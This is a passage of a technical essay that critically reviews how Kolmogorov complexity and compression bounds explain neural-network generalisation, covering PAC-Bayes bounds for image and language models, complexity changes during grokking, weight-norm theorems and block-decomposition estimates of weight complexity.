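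In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks much further by making them compressible during training. As in the random-subspace code described earlier, they trained only the coordinates in a random low-dimensional subspace, so only these need describing. They then rounded each coordinate to one of a few values (quantisation) and trained those values along with the coordinates. Finally, they used arithmetic coding, which gives more frequent values shorter codes.

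The CIFAR-10 network's description uses 3,500 coordinates, each with seven possible values. Each coordinate takes at most 2.8 bits, and the list of values and their frequencies adds about 200 bits. The search over settings also counts toward the length, so picking the best of eight configurations adds three bits. The whole description is 1.2 kilobytes, or about 9.8 kilobits.

The table lists the bounds, which hold with 95% confidence, beside the test errors of ordinary networks from experiments by Blier and Ollivier (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and Bornschein and colleagues (CIFAR-100). The pretrained networks were first trained on another dataset, street-number photographs for MNIST, and ImageNet for the other two.

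| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on test error | Bound when starting from a pretrained network | Test error of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% | 28.1% |

On ImageNet, the compressed size fell from the 358 kilobytes of the 2018 paper to 46, but the bound only fell to about 94%.

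On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds are well below the error rate of random guessing but many times higher than that of a good network. The penalty accounts for about 26 percentage points of the 58% bound on CIFAR-10. The rest is training error, so the compressed network must get roughly a third of its training images wrong. A larger subspace would reduce those errors but increase the penalty, and Lotfi and colleagues chose the size that gave the lowest total.

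Bounds can be much lower if part of the training set is used to choose the prior. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of CIFAR-10, computed the bound from only the remaining examples, and got 16.6%. But the best subspace then had zero dimensions, so the network learned nothing from the remaining examples, and the bound amounted to an ordinary validation test. They rightly conclude that such bounds explain very little, because all the learning happens on the data used to choose the prior. The bounds for pretrained networks have a milder form of this problem, since they cover the fine-tuning but not the pretraining.

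### Language models

Language models posed two further problems. The tokens in a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, counted whole documents as examples. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a bounded loss, but the log loss on a single token has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a share of one tenth, the loss on any token is at most 19 bits.

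They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, in a subspace of low-rank changes to its weight matrices. The bound on the compressed model's loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing. The bound is fairly close to the measured loss on new text, 10.5, but the model is poor and often writes ungrammatical strings of common words. The same architecture trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 4.35 bits per token, but its bound was 70.8, far worse than guessing.

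Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models had better bounds, and argue that this disproves the claim that larger language models are merely better at regurgitating their training data. The evidence for this is thin, because the bounds ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12 bits across five model sizes from 124 to 849 million weights, and did not fall steadily. The bounds also apply to the compressed models, which had little room to memorise anything.

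Counting tokens instead of documents makes n much larger. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses Azuma's inequality, which, unlike Hoeffding's, allows each term to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, ordinary models needed no special training, and their weights only had to be rounded to about two bits each. For LLaMA2, a family of language models in practical use, the bounds were 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion weights, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 15 for guessing. The largest model fits the text best, but its description is ten times as long as the smallest one's, which makes its penalty about three times as large.

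The resulting guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover new contexts. It limits the average loss when every context from the dataset stays fixed and only the next token is redrawn. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well by repeating the ones it has seen. They also estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak support, because almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well across a handful of models.

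Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for models whose losses vary little from token to token. They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and took checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight, close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. Let C be the length of the model's description in nats per training token, V the size of the vocabulary, and Σ a measure of how much the losses vary. Then the loss of the quantised and smoothed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

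C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by quantising.

In the worked example, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, these terms come to about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 nats in total. The training loss is about 2 nats, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. The actual generalisation gap of such models is very small, so the theorem explains only part of their success.

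The bound improves with scale, but at a fixed number of bits per weight its two largest terms stay the same. Finzi and colleagues argue that these terms should shrink too, based on an estimate of K from prequential code lengths that uses the subtraction criticised earlier. The estimate grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights, but it is not an upper bound on K, so the curves based on it are projections rather than guarantees. For the models they tested, these curves also lie above those from quantisation.

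### A shared bias towards low complexity

The Occam bound does not explain why short networks that fit the data exist. For most possible datasets they don't, because almost all labellings are incompressible. Under the related "no free lunch" theorems, no learner predicts new labels better than chance on average across all possible labellings. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes a 2023 proposal by Micah Goldblum and colleagues that Kolmogorov complexity explains generalisation. They argue that learning works despite these theorems because real datasets, unlike most possible datasets, have low complexity, and neural networks favour functions of low complexity.

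There is evidence for both halves. For the data, Lotfi and colleagues shortened the CIFAR-10 labels from 166 kilobits to about 70 with a two-part code that includes the network and takes its architecture and the images as given. For the networks, their 2023 paper cites a finding by Goldblum's group that language models prefer low-complexity number sequences, even before training.

Compression and generalisation also seem to go together. When the experimenters shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound on test error rose to 100%, whatever the size of the subspace. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained some GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and others on random sequences of the same integers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far sooner than the generated ones. This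 suggests that rules survive compression better than memorised examples, at least when the rules are as short as these.

In another experiment, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, compressed better on CIFAR-10 than fully connected networks with the same number of weights. After the experimenters shuffled the pixels, the convolutional networks became much less compressible and lost their advantage. The fully connected networks were unaffected, so the permutation must have been the same for every image. Writing down a permutation of 1,024 pixels takes 8.8 kilobits, and a program could use it to unscramble each image before running the original convolutional network. Shuffling therefore raises the complexity of a good classifier by at most 8.8 kilobits, and by far less if a seed generated the permutation.

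The compression method cannot find this program, because it searches only within the given architecture. Its results show that convolutional networks suit natural images. They are weaker evidence that networks and data are both biased toward low K in general, since the measured size leaves out the description of the architecture and depends heavily on which architecture is used.

### The compressed network and the one in use

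Every guarantee above applies to the network that the short code describes, which may behave quite differently from the one people use, as happened with GPT-2. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues left open whether the two networks could be related. Their token-level work is a partial answer, because it starts from ordinary models and changes them only by rounding and smoothing.

Zhang and Louis (2025) raise this objection to the image bounds in *Position*. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards the test error as the training set grew. In their view, the bounds are tight mainly because of this error, and so measure the quality of the compression scheme instead of explaining how the original network generalises. This seems right about the original network. But the theorem predicts that the compressed network's training and test errors will be close, so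 it still guarantees that this network, though a weak classifier, will not do much worse on new data.

They also found that the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set, or between MNIST and CIFAR-10. This criticism is less convincing because the dimension of the subspace apparently stayed fixed in these tests. The code length is roughly the number of coordinates times the bits per coordinate, so it can hardly change if the dimension doesn't. When Lotfi and colleagues chose the dimension separately for each dataset, it rose from 1,000 for MNIST to 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

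Zhang and Louis instead favour a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set. In their experiments on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the bound ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the decline in error as the data grew. But it does not depend on how the network is trained, and they compute it with an approximation that leaves out the features a network learns. It therefore cannot show whether a particular training run has memorised its data.

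### What a long description leaves open

The guarantee holds in one direction only, because a network with high complexity can still generalise perfectly. Suppose we alter a good classifier to give half a million bits of random answers on inputs that never occur in practice. Its K(f) rises by about 500 kilobits and the penalty exceeds 1, but its error on new examples stays the same. Lotfi and colleagues write that they "make no claims about the reverse direction".

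A network with a short description has little room to memorise labels. If the description is 9.8 kilobits long, the network can store at most about 3,000 random labels from ten classes, equivalent to 6% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 training set.

A short description that fits the data perfectly guarantees good predictions only on examples from the same source. Yang and colleagues studied two kinds of language model that solve problems in steps. One reads everything written so far, and the other sees only the current subproblem. Given enough training data, the models that read everything matched the others on new problems from the training distribution. But their accuracy collapsed on sequences only modestly longer than those in training, while the others stayed accurate. A model that reads everything could, for instance, learn to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the answer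 in every training problem. As with the coloured digits, a preference for low complexity favours such a shortcut if its description is shorter than the intended rule's.

A failed attempt to compress a network does not show that its complexity is high. Lotfi and colleagues repeated their procedure with pruning, which deletes the least important weights, in place of subspace training. The description of the CIFAR-10 network took 57.8 kilobytes instead of 1.2, and the bound on test error was 100% instead of 58.2%. The networks were trained separately, so the comparison does not show how far either could be compressed, but someone who had tried only pruning might have concluded that networks for this task do not compress. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* notes that no general procedure can identify which information in a network's weights is random, so there is no generic way to remove it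 before compressing.

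## Grokking: complexity before and after a network generalises

The comparisons so far have mostly been between different trained networks. Grokking allows a comparison within a single run, because the same network first memorises its training data and much later generalises. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered it in *Grokking*, using a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned division modulo 97. The answer to a/b is the whole number c from 0 to 96 for which b × c leaves the remainder a when divided by 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input gave no information about the numbers' sizes or digits. It trained on half of the possible questions and fitted them almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly changed until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million.

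The delay depends on the amount of training data, the network's width and the weight decay. Power and colleagues found that it typically occurs when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise, whereas with more data the two accuracies rose together. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) fitted a formula to 384 configurations of a simpler network. In this formula, doubling the data divides the time to generalisation by four, while doubling the width divides it by only 1.2. According to Google PAIR, a research team, a network with too little weight decay memorises its training data but doesn't generalise. A moderate amount produces grokking, more makes training and test loss fall together, and too much prevents learning.

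### Two descriptions of one table

There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 division questions modulo 97, so a training set of half the table has 4,656 entries. Each answer is one of 97 possibilities and takes about 6.6 bits, so listing all the training answers takes about 31 kilobits. A program that finds a/b by trying each c until bc ≡ a (mod 97) takes a few hundred bits in any reasonable language. Both the list and the program give every training answer, but only the program also gives the answers in the other half of the table.

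However, the answers take 31 kilobits in a code that treats each one as arbitrary. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is lower, as with the lookup table for MNIST, because a program can apply the rule to the training questions and leave the rest blank. Specifying which 4,656 of the 9,312 questions are in the training set takes about 9.3 kilobits if they were chosen at random, and almost none if a known seed generated the choice. A real network that has memorised the table gives particular wrong answers to the other questions instead of leaving them blank, but the training code and the seed determine those answers too.

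The replay argument is especially strong here because a short program can generate the training data. K(θ) is therefore at most the combined length of the rule, the training code, the seeds and the step number, both before and after the network generalises, so we have no reason to expect it to fall much when grokking occurs. If the compressed size of the weights does fall, it is because the compressor cannot find the replay program and has to rely on regularities in the weights.

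### Coarse-graining the weights

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, Branton DeMoss and four colleagues tracked the compressed size of networks during training. When they compressed the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, the size barely changed, because most of each file recorded the random detail mentioned earlier. The only hint of a change was that some networks' files shrank slightly around the time the networks generalised.

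DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression. Just as the JPEG format discards detail that people hardly notice in a photograph, one can discard detail in the weights that hardly affects the training loss. They define the complexity of a network with weights θ, at a tolerance ε, as

the smallest K(θ̂) among weights θ̂ with |L(θ, D) − L(θ̂, D)| < ε,

where L is the average training loss. Nobody can compute this minimum, so they search for short files in four steps.

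1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each consisting of one column times one row, with a strength called a singular value. Keep the strongest until their singular values add up to a fraction τ of the total. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 entries, while k of these pieces take 640 × k numbers, so this saves space only if k is at most 102. Otherwise, keep the matrix as it is.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
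3. Compute the training loss with the new weights, and reject them if it has changed by ε or more.
4. Compress the accepted weights with bzip2.

An optimisation program repeats the steps with different values of τ and Δ, and the size of the smallest file is the estimate. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than without coarse-graining. Judging by the published dimensions, their one-layer networks had about 230,000 weights. These take about 7 megabits uncompressed, so the coarse-grained files were probably around 200 kilobits.

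The experiments trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% of the table for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. They used six random seeds and a tolerance of 1. Some networks had no regularisation, some had weight decay, and some had weight decay plus two other regularisers. One added noise to the weights at every step, so that the network could not rely on their low-order digits. The other penalised spectral entropy, which is low when a few singular values dominate a matrix. The exponential of spectral entropy is the effective rank, roughly the number of significant singular values.

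In the networks with regularisation, the estimated complexity rose as they memorised the training set and fell as they generalised. In those without it, complexity rose and stayed high, and they did not generalise during the experiment. The original run by Power and colleagues did generalise without weight decay, but it used half the table and ran for a million steps.

### What the tolerance contributes

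A tolerance of 1 is loose, but not loose enough for coarse-graining to erase memorised answers. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the tolerance is 1.44 bits per example, or up to 3.7 kilobits over the addition task's 2,550 or so training examples. The answers to those examples take 6.8 bits each, or 17.4 kilobits in total, so a network that had stored them one by one would still have to keep nearly 14 kilobits after coarse-graining.

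The tolerance does, however, determine where the curve begins. An untrained network has nearly the same loss as one whose weights are all zero, because both perform at chance. The procedure can therefore replace the random initial weights with zeros, which compress to almost nothing, so the rise during memorisation starts from an artificially low point. When DeMoss and colleagues varied the tolerance, looser values gave smaller files, but complexity still rose and then fell. They point out that MDL would choose the tolerance automatically, by minimising the file size plus the code length of the training data under the coarse weights.

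The choice of loss also matters, because a network can become easier to coarse-grain without computing a simpler function. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) showed this with accuracy as the loss in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97 and counted how many of the 128 pieces of its first weight matrix it needed. To preserve 99% of its test accuracy, the network needed 110 pieces around the time it generalised, and about 7,500 steps later it needed 65. To keep its outputs within 10% of their original values, however, it needed 122 at both stages. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one had more than quadrupled between the two stages, so deleting pieces distorted the outputs without changing which was largest.

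The log loss should have a milder form of the same weakness, since it is close to zero for any confident correct answer. This weakness probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues. They used transformers, and in the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, the stricter count based on outputs also fell, from 27–53 pieces per matrix to 8–13.

The result also depends on the compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall in complexity disappeared for networks trained on addition and subtraction with only weight decay. The networks with the full set of penalties gave the smallest files, but they had been trained to have a low effective rank and to ignore fine digits, and the compressor exploits both properties. Their advantage over weight decay may therefore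 be smaller under another compressor. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that complexity fell during grokking when they used a very different estimate, which looks up small blocks of the weights in a table.

### Whether compression comes first

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking, but their curves show only that the two coincide. Complexity was high at memorisation whether or not the network later generalised, so a single measurement at that point would not have predicted the outcome. The compressed file sizes do not guarantee generalisation either, since all of the published Occam bounds were vacuous. With 2,550 examples, a network would have to compress to about 7 kilobits for the bound to be informative. Their regulariser did induce grokking, but it included weight decay, which induced grokking by itself.

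Mehendale and Chopra tested the order of events more directly. All 29 of their transformers that generalised had memorised the training set within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of one of the main weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, whether it got there early or late. The rank had started falling earlier, typically when test accuracy was around a third, and hardly ever before test accuracy had started to rise. The effective rank fell by 15 to 23% over the same period in networks that never generalised, compared with 60% in those that did.

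They also forced the matrix to have a low rank from the start by writing it as a product of two smaller matrices. Writing it this way changes the speed of learning even when the rank is unrestricted, so they compared each restricted network with an unrestricted one written the same way. The unrestricted networks took 14,100 steps on average to generalise, and those limited to rank 32 took 14,350. With a limit of 16, only three of five networks generalised, although the finished solution needs a rank of just 13. When they limited the rank of the matrix that represents the input numbers, 15 of 20 networks failed to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause.

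The experiment is convincing for rank, but rank is only one way for a network to be simple, and a limit imposed from the start restricts how training reaches a solution as well as the solution itself. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that training may need a large capacity to find a simple answer. The experiment rules out the idea that compressing a network's matrices early will make it generalise sooner, but it does not show whether a preference for short descriptions determines which solution the network eventually reaches.

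Measured by the effective rank of its input representation, a network can also predict perfectly before most of its compression has happened. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that this rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after a simple network had generalised, so measuring it at the transition gave a value three to five times too high. In a transformer, 87% of the fall had happened by the time it generalised, but only 25% when the transformer also normalised the activations in each layer.

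Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measured the complexity of the network's function instead of its weights, which avoids the problem of leftover noise. Their linear mapping number estimates how many different linear functions one would need to imitate the network on a set of inputs. For each pair of inputs, they check whether the outputs change in a straight line as one input is gradually changed into the other. Inputs that pass this test can share a linear function. On three tasks (addition modulo 31, combining permutations, and a bitwise logical operation), the number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, roughly in proportion to the test loss, while the weight norm had a more complicated relationship with the loss. But on the logical task the number rose again after the network had generalised, from about 15 to 20, before falling once more. Liu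 and colleagues suspect that the network switched between two correct solutions, one that treats three cases for each of five digits and one that treats four. If so, the network's complexity rose by a third while it continued to generalise equally well.

A network that has grokked can later stop generalising. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on a subset of MNIST for about ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy rose, as in ordinary grokking, and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The weight norm and three other common measures of progress did not reveal the collapse. Prakash and Martin did not measure coarse-grained file size. Doing so would be a good test of whether complexity governs generalisation, because if it does, the file size should rise again when test accuracy collapses.

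### Room to memorise and time to memorise

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether two-layer transformers grok as soon as they are large enough to memorise half the division table modulo 97. They found that networks with more capacity than this required generalised immediately, with no period of memorisation beforehand. Memorising half the table takes 31 kilobits. Song and Ye estimated a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight by training networks of different widths on random labels, so about 39,000 weights should be enough.

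Song and Ye explain this by speed. For each network, they measured how long it took to memorise random labels with the same total information as the table, and how long it took to generalise on the real table. Larger networks memorise faster. The number of passes through the data depends mainly on the share f of the network's capacity that the labels would fill, and is approximately

12 × e^(11.1 f).

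A network needs about 3,100 passes through its training data to memorise it if doing so fills half its capacity, but only 37 if it fills a tenth. Larger networks also generalise faster, but the time to generalise falls less steeply with size, so above a certain size the network memorises first and then groks. Across ten moduli, the sizes at which the two times crossed were in nearly the same order as the sizes at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988, although grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted.

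Song and Ye fitted separate formulas for the two times to ten moduli between 97 and 139, and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Grokking did become rarer, and it was absent at 193, 197 and 199, but they still found five cases between 173 and 191. The time to generalise is also hard to isolate, because a network may be memorising while it learns the rule. The results still count against the idea that a network stores whichever description is shorter. The rule is far shorter than the table for networks of every size, but large networks store the table first because they can do so quickly.

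### Weight norm and the shortest program

Weight decay often triggers grokking, and the theorem by Musat mentioned at the start links small weights to short programs. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again and gain one more position of working memory each time. They can therefore carry out any computation. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Let ‖θ‖_p^p be the sum of the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power p, where p = 2 gives the usual weight-decay penalty. For the smallest such sum among networks that compute f,

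min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log K(f) as K(f) → ∞,

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. Every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so the network has at most N = ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p nonzero weights. After deleting units that receive no input, one can state the position of each remaining weight in about log N bits, which gives a program of N log N bits plus a smaller term. In the other direction, one encodes a program of n bits in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ. Each nonzero entry can be in many places, so it carries about log n bits, and n / log n of them are enough. A small circuit reads the program from the matrix, and the rest of the network runs it.

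The construction in the proof approaches the limit slowly. For a program of a million bits, n / log n is about 50,000, but the matrix needs about 376,000 nonzero entries. The construction comes within 10% of the formula only for programs longer than 2^370 bits, though a different one might do better.

Musat also shows that, again in the limit, minimising the training loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code, provided training reaches the global minimum and the strength of the penalty suits the task. The right strength grows with the logarithm of the total code length, so a rough guess of that length is enough. Nothing comparable seems to hold for random networks. If one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from the same distribution, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output.

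DeMoss and colleagues report that weight decay alone does not guarantee low complexity, because a network can keep detail in the fine digits of small weights. This is compatible with the half of Musat's proof that translates networks into programs. The translation works for any weights, including those that ordinary training finds, but the resulting bound depends heavily on δ. Suppose a network has 230,000 weights with a typical size of 0.05, and rounding them to multiples of 0.01 does no harm. With p = 2, N is 230,000 × 25, or 5.75 million, and N log N is about 129 megabits, some 17 times the size of the uncompressed weights. Finer rounding increases this further. A small norm implies a short program only if most weights are exactly zero, or if the rounding steps are so coarse that the weights have no fine digits. The networks that grokked in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments were also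 not looped, so the equivalence does not cover them.

Grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. Kataria found that it fell steadily during the transition, but Prakash and Martin observed grokking without weight decay while the norm was rising. In the one-hidden-layer network of Mehendale and Chopra, removing weight decay hardly changed when generalisation occurred. A norm penalty can even move a network away from a correct solution. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments that started with perfect solutions to algorithmic tasks in recurrent networks, which also apply the same weights repeatedly. Further training with norm penalties moved the weights away, whereas a penalty based on description length did not.

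## Estimating complexity directly from the weights

Coarse-graining uses the training loss to decide which details of the weights to discard. Another approach uses only the weights. It treats a weight matrix as a pattern of bits and estimates the length of the shortest program that prints that pattern.

### What small Turing machines print

Suppose someone feeds coin flips to the universal machine U as its program. The probability that U prints x and halts is

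m(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x.

The shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. Levin's coding theorem adds that the other programs raise it by at most a constant factor, which gives

K(x) = log 1/m(x) + O(1).

Strings with short programs are therefore the ones that random programs print often. The Coding Theorem Method uses this to estimate complexity from frequency. It runs every Turing machine of some small size, counts how often each output appears among the machines that halt, and takes the logarithm of one over that frequency as the output's complexity. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest survey covered 26 trillion machines with five states and two symbols and took 450 days of processor time. Such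 surveys yield complexity tables for short strings and for square patterns of up to 4 × 4 bits.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objects that the method ignores the constant in the coding theorem. The theorem's proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code. He estimates that describing this machine takes far more than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits. He also finds that the probabilities in *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015), a paper by the method's developers, add up to infinity because the paper weights the i-th machine by 1/i. He concludes that the method as it stands is only suggestive.

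The developers' own evidence predates this criticism and doesn't resolve it. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) found that the estimates agree with the number of instructions the small machines use to print each string. This supports the method for ranking short patterns but leaves the constant undetermined, and the constant matters when someone adds many estimates together.

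The Block Decomposition Method does exactly that. A weight matrix is much larger than 4 × 4, so the method cuts it into blocks, looks up each distinct block once, and adds the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs:

BDM(W) = the sum, over distinct blocks b, of (table value of b + log n_b).

*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) justifies the second term by noting that the complexity of a repeated object grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. This is true of copies in a row, but if the copies are scattered, a program must also specify where they go, and the formula leaves that out. For example, a matrix might consist of a million blocks, half of them A and half B. If A and B alternate, a short program can print the matrix, but if coin flips decided the order, its complexity is about a million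 bits. BDM equals the two table values plus 38 bits in both cases.

The estimate thus depends only on which blocks occur and how often. Any error in a table value also enters the sum once per distinct block. With 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks, an unknown constant of 100 bits in each table value could shift the total by up to 6.6 megabits. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) acknowledges that the method behaves like Shannon entropy when it loses accuracy. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a variant based on reusable code.

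### Scoring a network plane by plane

The tables cover only binary patterns, so earlier studies of neural networks reduced each weight to a single bit, such as its sign. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues keep more than one bit of each weight in their Quantized Block Decomposition method (QuBD).

1. In each weight matrix, clip the most extreme 0.1% of the values and round every weight to one of 256 evenly spaced levels, numbered in binary from 0 to 255.
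2. Split the matrix into eight bit-planes. The top plane holds the first binary digit of every weight, the next plane the second digit, and so on.
3. Cut each plane into 4 × 4 blocks and compute its BDM value.
4. Add up the values and divide by the total for an untrained network of the same shape.

A ratio of 100% means that the trained network looks as complex as an untrained one.

For large matrices, the estimate is far from K. The largest matrix in one of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' networks has 4,096 × 2,048 weights, so each plane has 524,288 blocks, eight times the number of possible patterns. A plane of random bits that size would have a complexity of about 8.4 megabits. Even if the table entries averaged 30 bits, BDM would come to only about 2.2 megabits, so it isn't an upper bound on K. They call this problem saturation and calculate that it sets in at around 2.4 million weights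 per plane. In their tests on synthetic arrays, QuBD could still tell an ordered array from a shuffled copy. They also prove that keeping more planes brings the rounded weights closer in complexity to the original ones, assuming the planes are independent. But the proof concerns ideal complexities and doesn't cover errors in the tables or the block formula.

They first applied QuBD to 100 pretrained image models with between 1 and 100 million weights. The top plane had a median ratio of 89%, while the lowest planes stayed near 100%. The top plane's ratio depends heavily on clipping. It fell to 78% when they clipped a tenth as many weights, and to 35% when they clipped none.

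A single outlier can have this effect. Suppose one weight in a matrix is 1.0 and all the others lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The midpoint of the range is 0.45, so every other weight has 0 as its first digit and the top plane is almost all zeros. Untrained networks usually have no such outliers, so the ratio can fall because training has produced a few large weights, even if the others form no pattern.

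Some of the structure is in how the weights are arranged. When the experimenters reordered the weights of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, so that weights from the same filter were no longer adjacent, the ratio rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. Neighbouring weights in a filter are evidently similar. A more general test would be to shuffle all the trained weights within each matrix and measure again, but the experimenters did full shuffles only on synthetic arrays.

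### Following training

The main evidence on learning comes from four networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, trained on 100 to 40,000 Fashion-MNIST images. With more training images, test accuracy rose and the QuBD ratio fell.

The paper leaves it unclear how far the complexity fell. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that the largest network's complexity fell to about 5% of its initial value. But one of their tables lists a ratio of 95.5% for a network with 86% accuracy, which would mean a fall of only about 5%. They call this figure a reduction in the accompanying text, and use the same word in the heading of another table, which gives 96.3% for the largest network. If these figures are reductions, they agree with the fall to 5%, but they don't fit the paper's definition of the quantity as a ratio. The training curve for a similar network suggests a small fall, because its axis runs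 only from 92% to 100%. Complexity fell on either reading, and the objections below don't depend on the size of the fall.

In that training run, the ratio fell at first and then rose as the network began to overfit. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of a small vision transformer fell along with its loss. In a grokking experiment on addition modulo 97, the ratio stayed high while the network memorised, began to fall once the validation loss had reached zero, and kept falling. This agrees with Mehendale and Chopra's evidence that most of the compression follows generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues' estimates rose during memorisation, whereas the QuBD ratio had little room to rise because QuBD treats the untrained weights as almost maximally complex.

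For the Pythia model with a billion weights, QuBD fell during training and kept falling after the loss levelled off. Most of the fall in the top plane came late in training. The model was trained for only one pass over its data, so this run can't show what happens when a language model overfits.

Two simpler measures did worse than QuBD. Gzip, a common compression program, did not track test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when applied to the raw weights, and neither did BDM applied to binarised weights. The binarised estimate also missed the fall in Pythia. Gzip probably failed because the low-order digits of the weights look random, which is also why bzip2 failed in the grokking experiments. The trends were easier to see when Bakhtiarifard and colleagues ran gzip on the separate bit-planes. Much of QuBD's advantage may therefore come from rounding the weights and separating their digits, and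 little from the tables of Turing machines.

The paper also suggests using QuBD to decide how coarsely to round a network's weights. In five ImageNet classifiers, only the top five of 16 planes were clearly simpler than in untrained networks, and accuracy held up well when the weights were rounded to between four and six bits. The lower planes can be discarded because the network doesn't use them. The paper describes them as containing little algorithmic information, but in Kolmogorov's sense a plane of random bits contains as much information as a plane can hold.

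### Why training cannot simplify the initial weights

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues start from the premise that untrained weights are highly complex and cannot be compressed. On an ordinary computer this is false, because the training code A includes a pseudorandom generator that produces the initial weights θ₀ from the seed s. Therefore

K(θ₀) ≤ K(A) + K(s) + O(1).

With the code and seed sizes from the earlier replay example, the complexity of the largest Fashion-MNIST network's initial weights is at most about 0.1% of their size. For the 100 image models, the experimenters generated the untrained networks from a fixed seed, so their software contains a short program that produces the initial weights.

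Given the code and the seed, the initial weights have a complexity of O(1), which is as low as complexity can go. For any weights θ that training might produce,

K(θ|A, s) ≥ K(θ₀|A, s) − O(1).

Training therefore cannot reduce the complexity of the weights, given A and s, by more than a constant. Without conditioning on A and s, K can fall by at most K(θ₀). Even setting every weight to zero would lower it by at most 0.1% of the size of the weights.

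K will normally rise during training on real data. If the code and seed are fixed and the training set is drawn repeatedly from the same source, the average of K(θ|A, s) is at least the entropy of the final weights, because no prefix code can have an average length below the entropy. This entropy is zero before training, since the initial weights don't depend on the data, and becomes positive once different training sets lead to different weights, as they almost always do. For example, a network that fits 40,000 random labels in ten classes must store nearly 133 kilobits about them. Nobody can prove such a figure for a particular network trained on photographs, but the argument gives no reason to expect K to fall.

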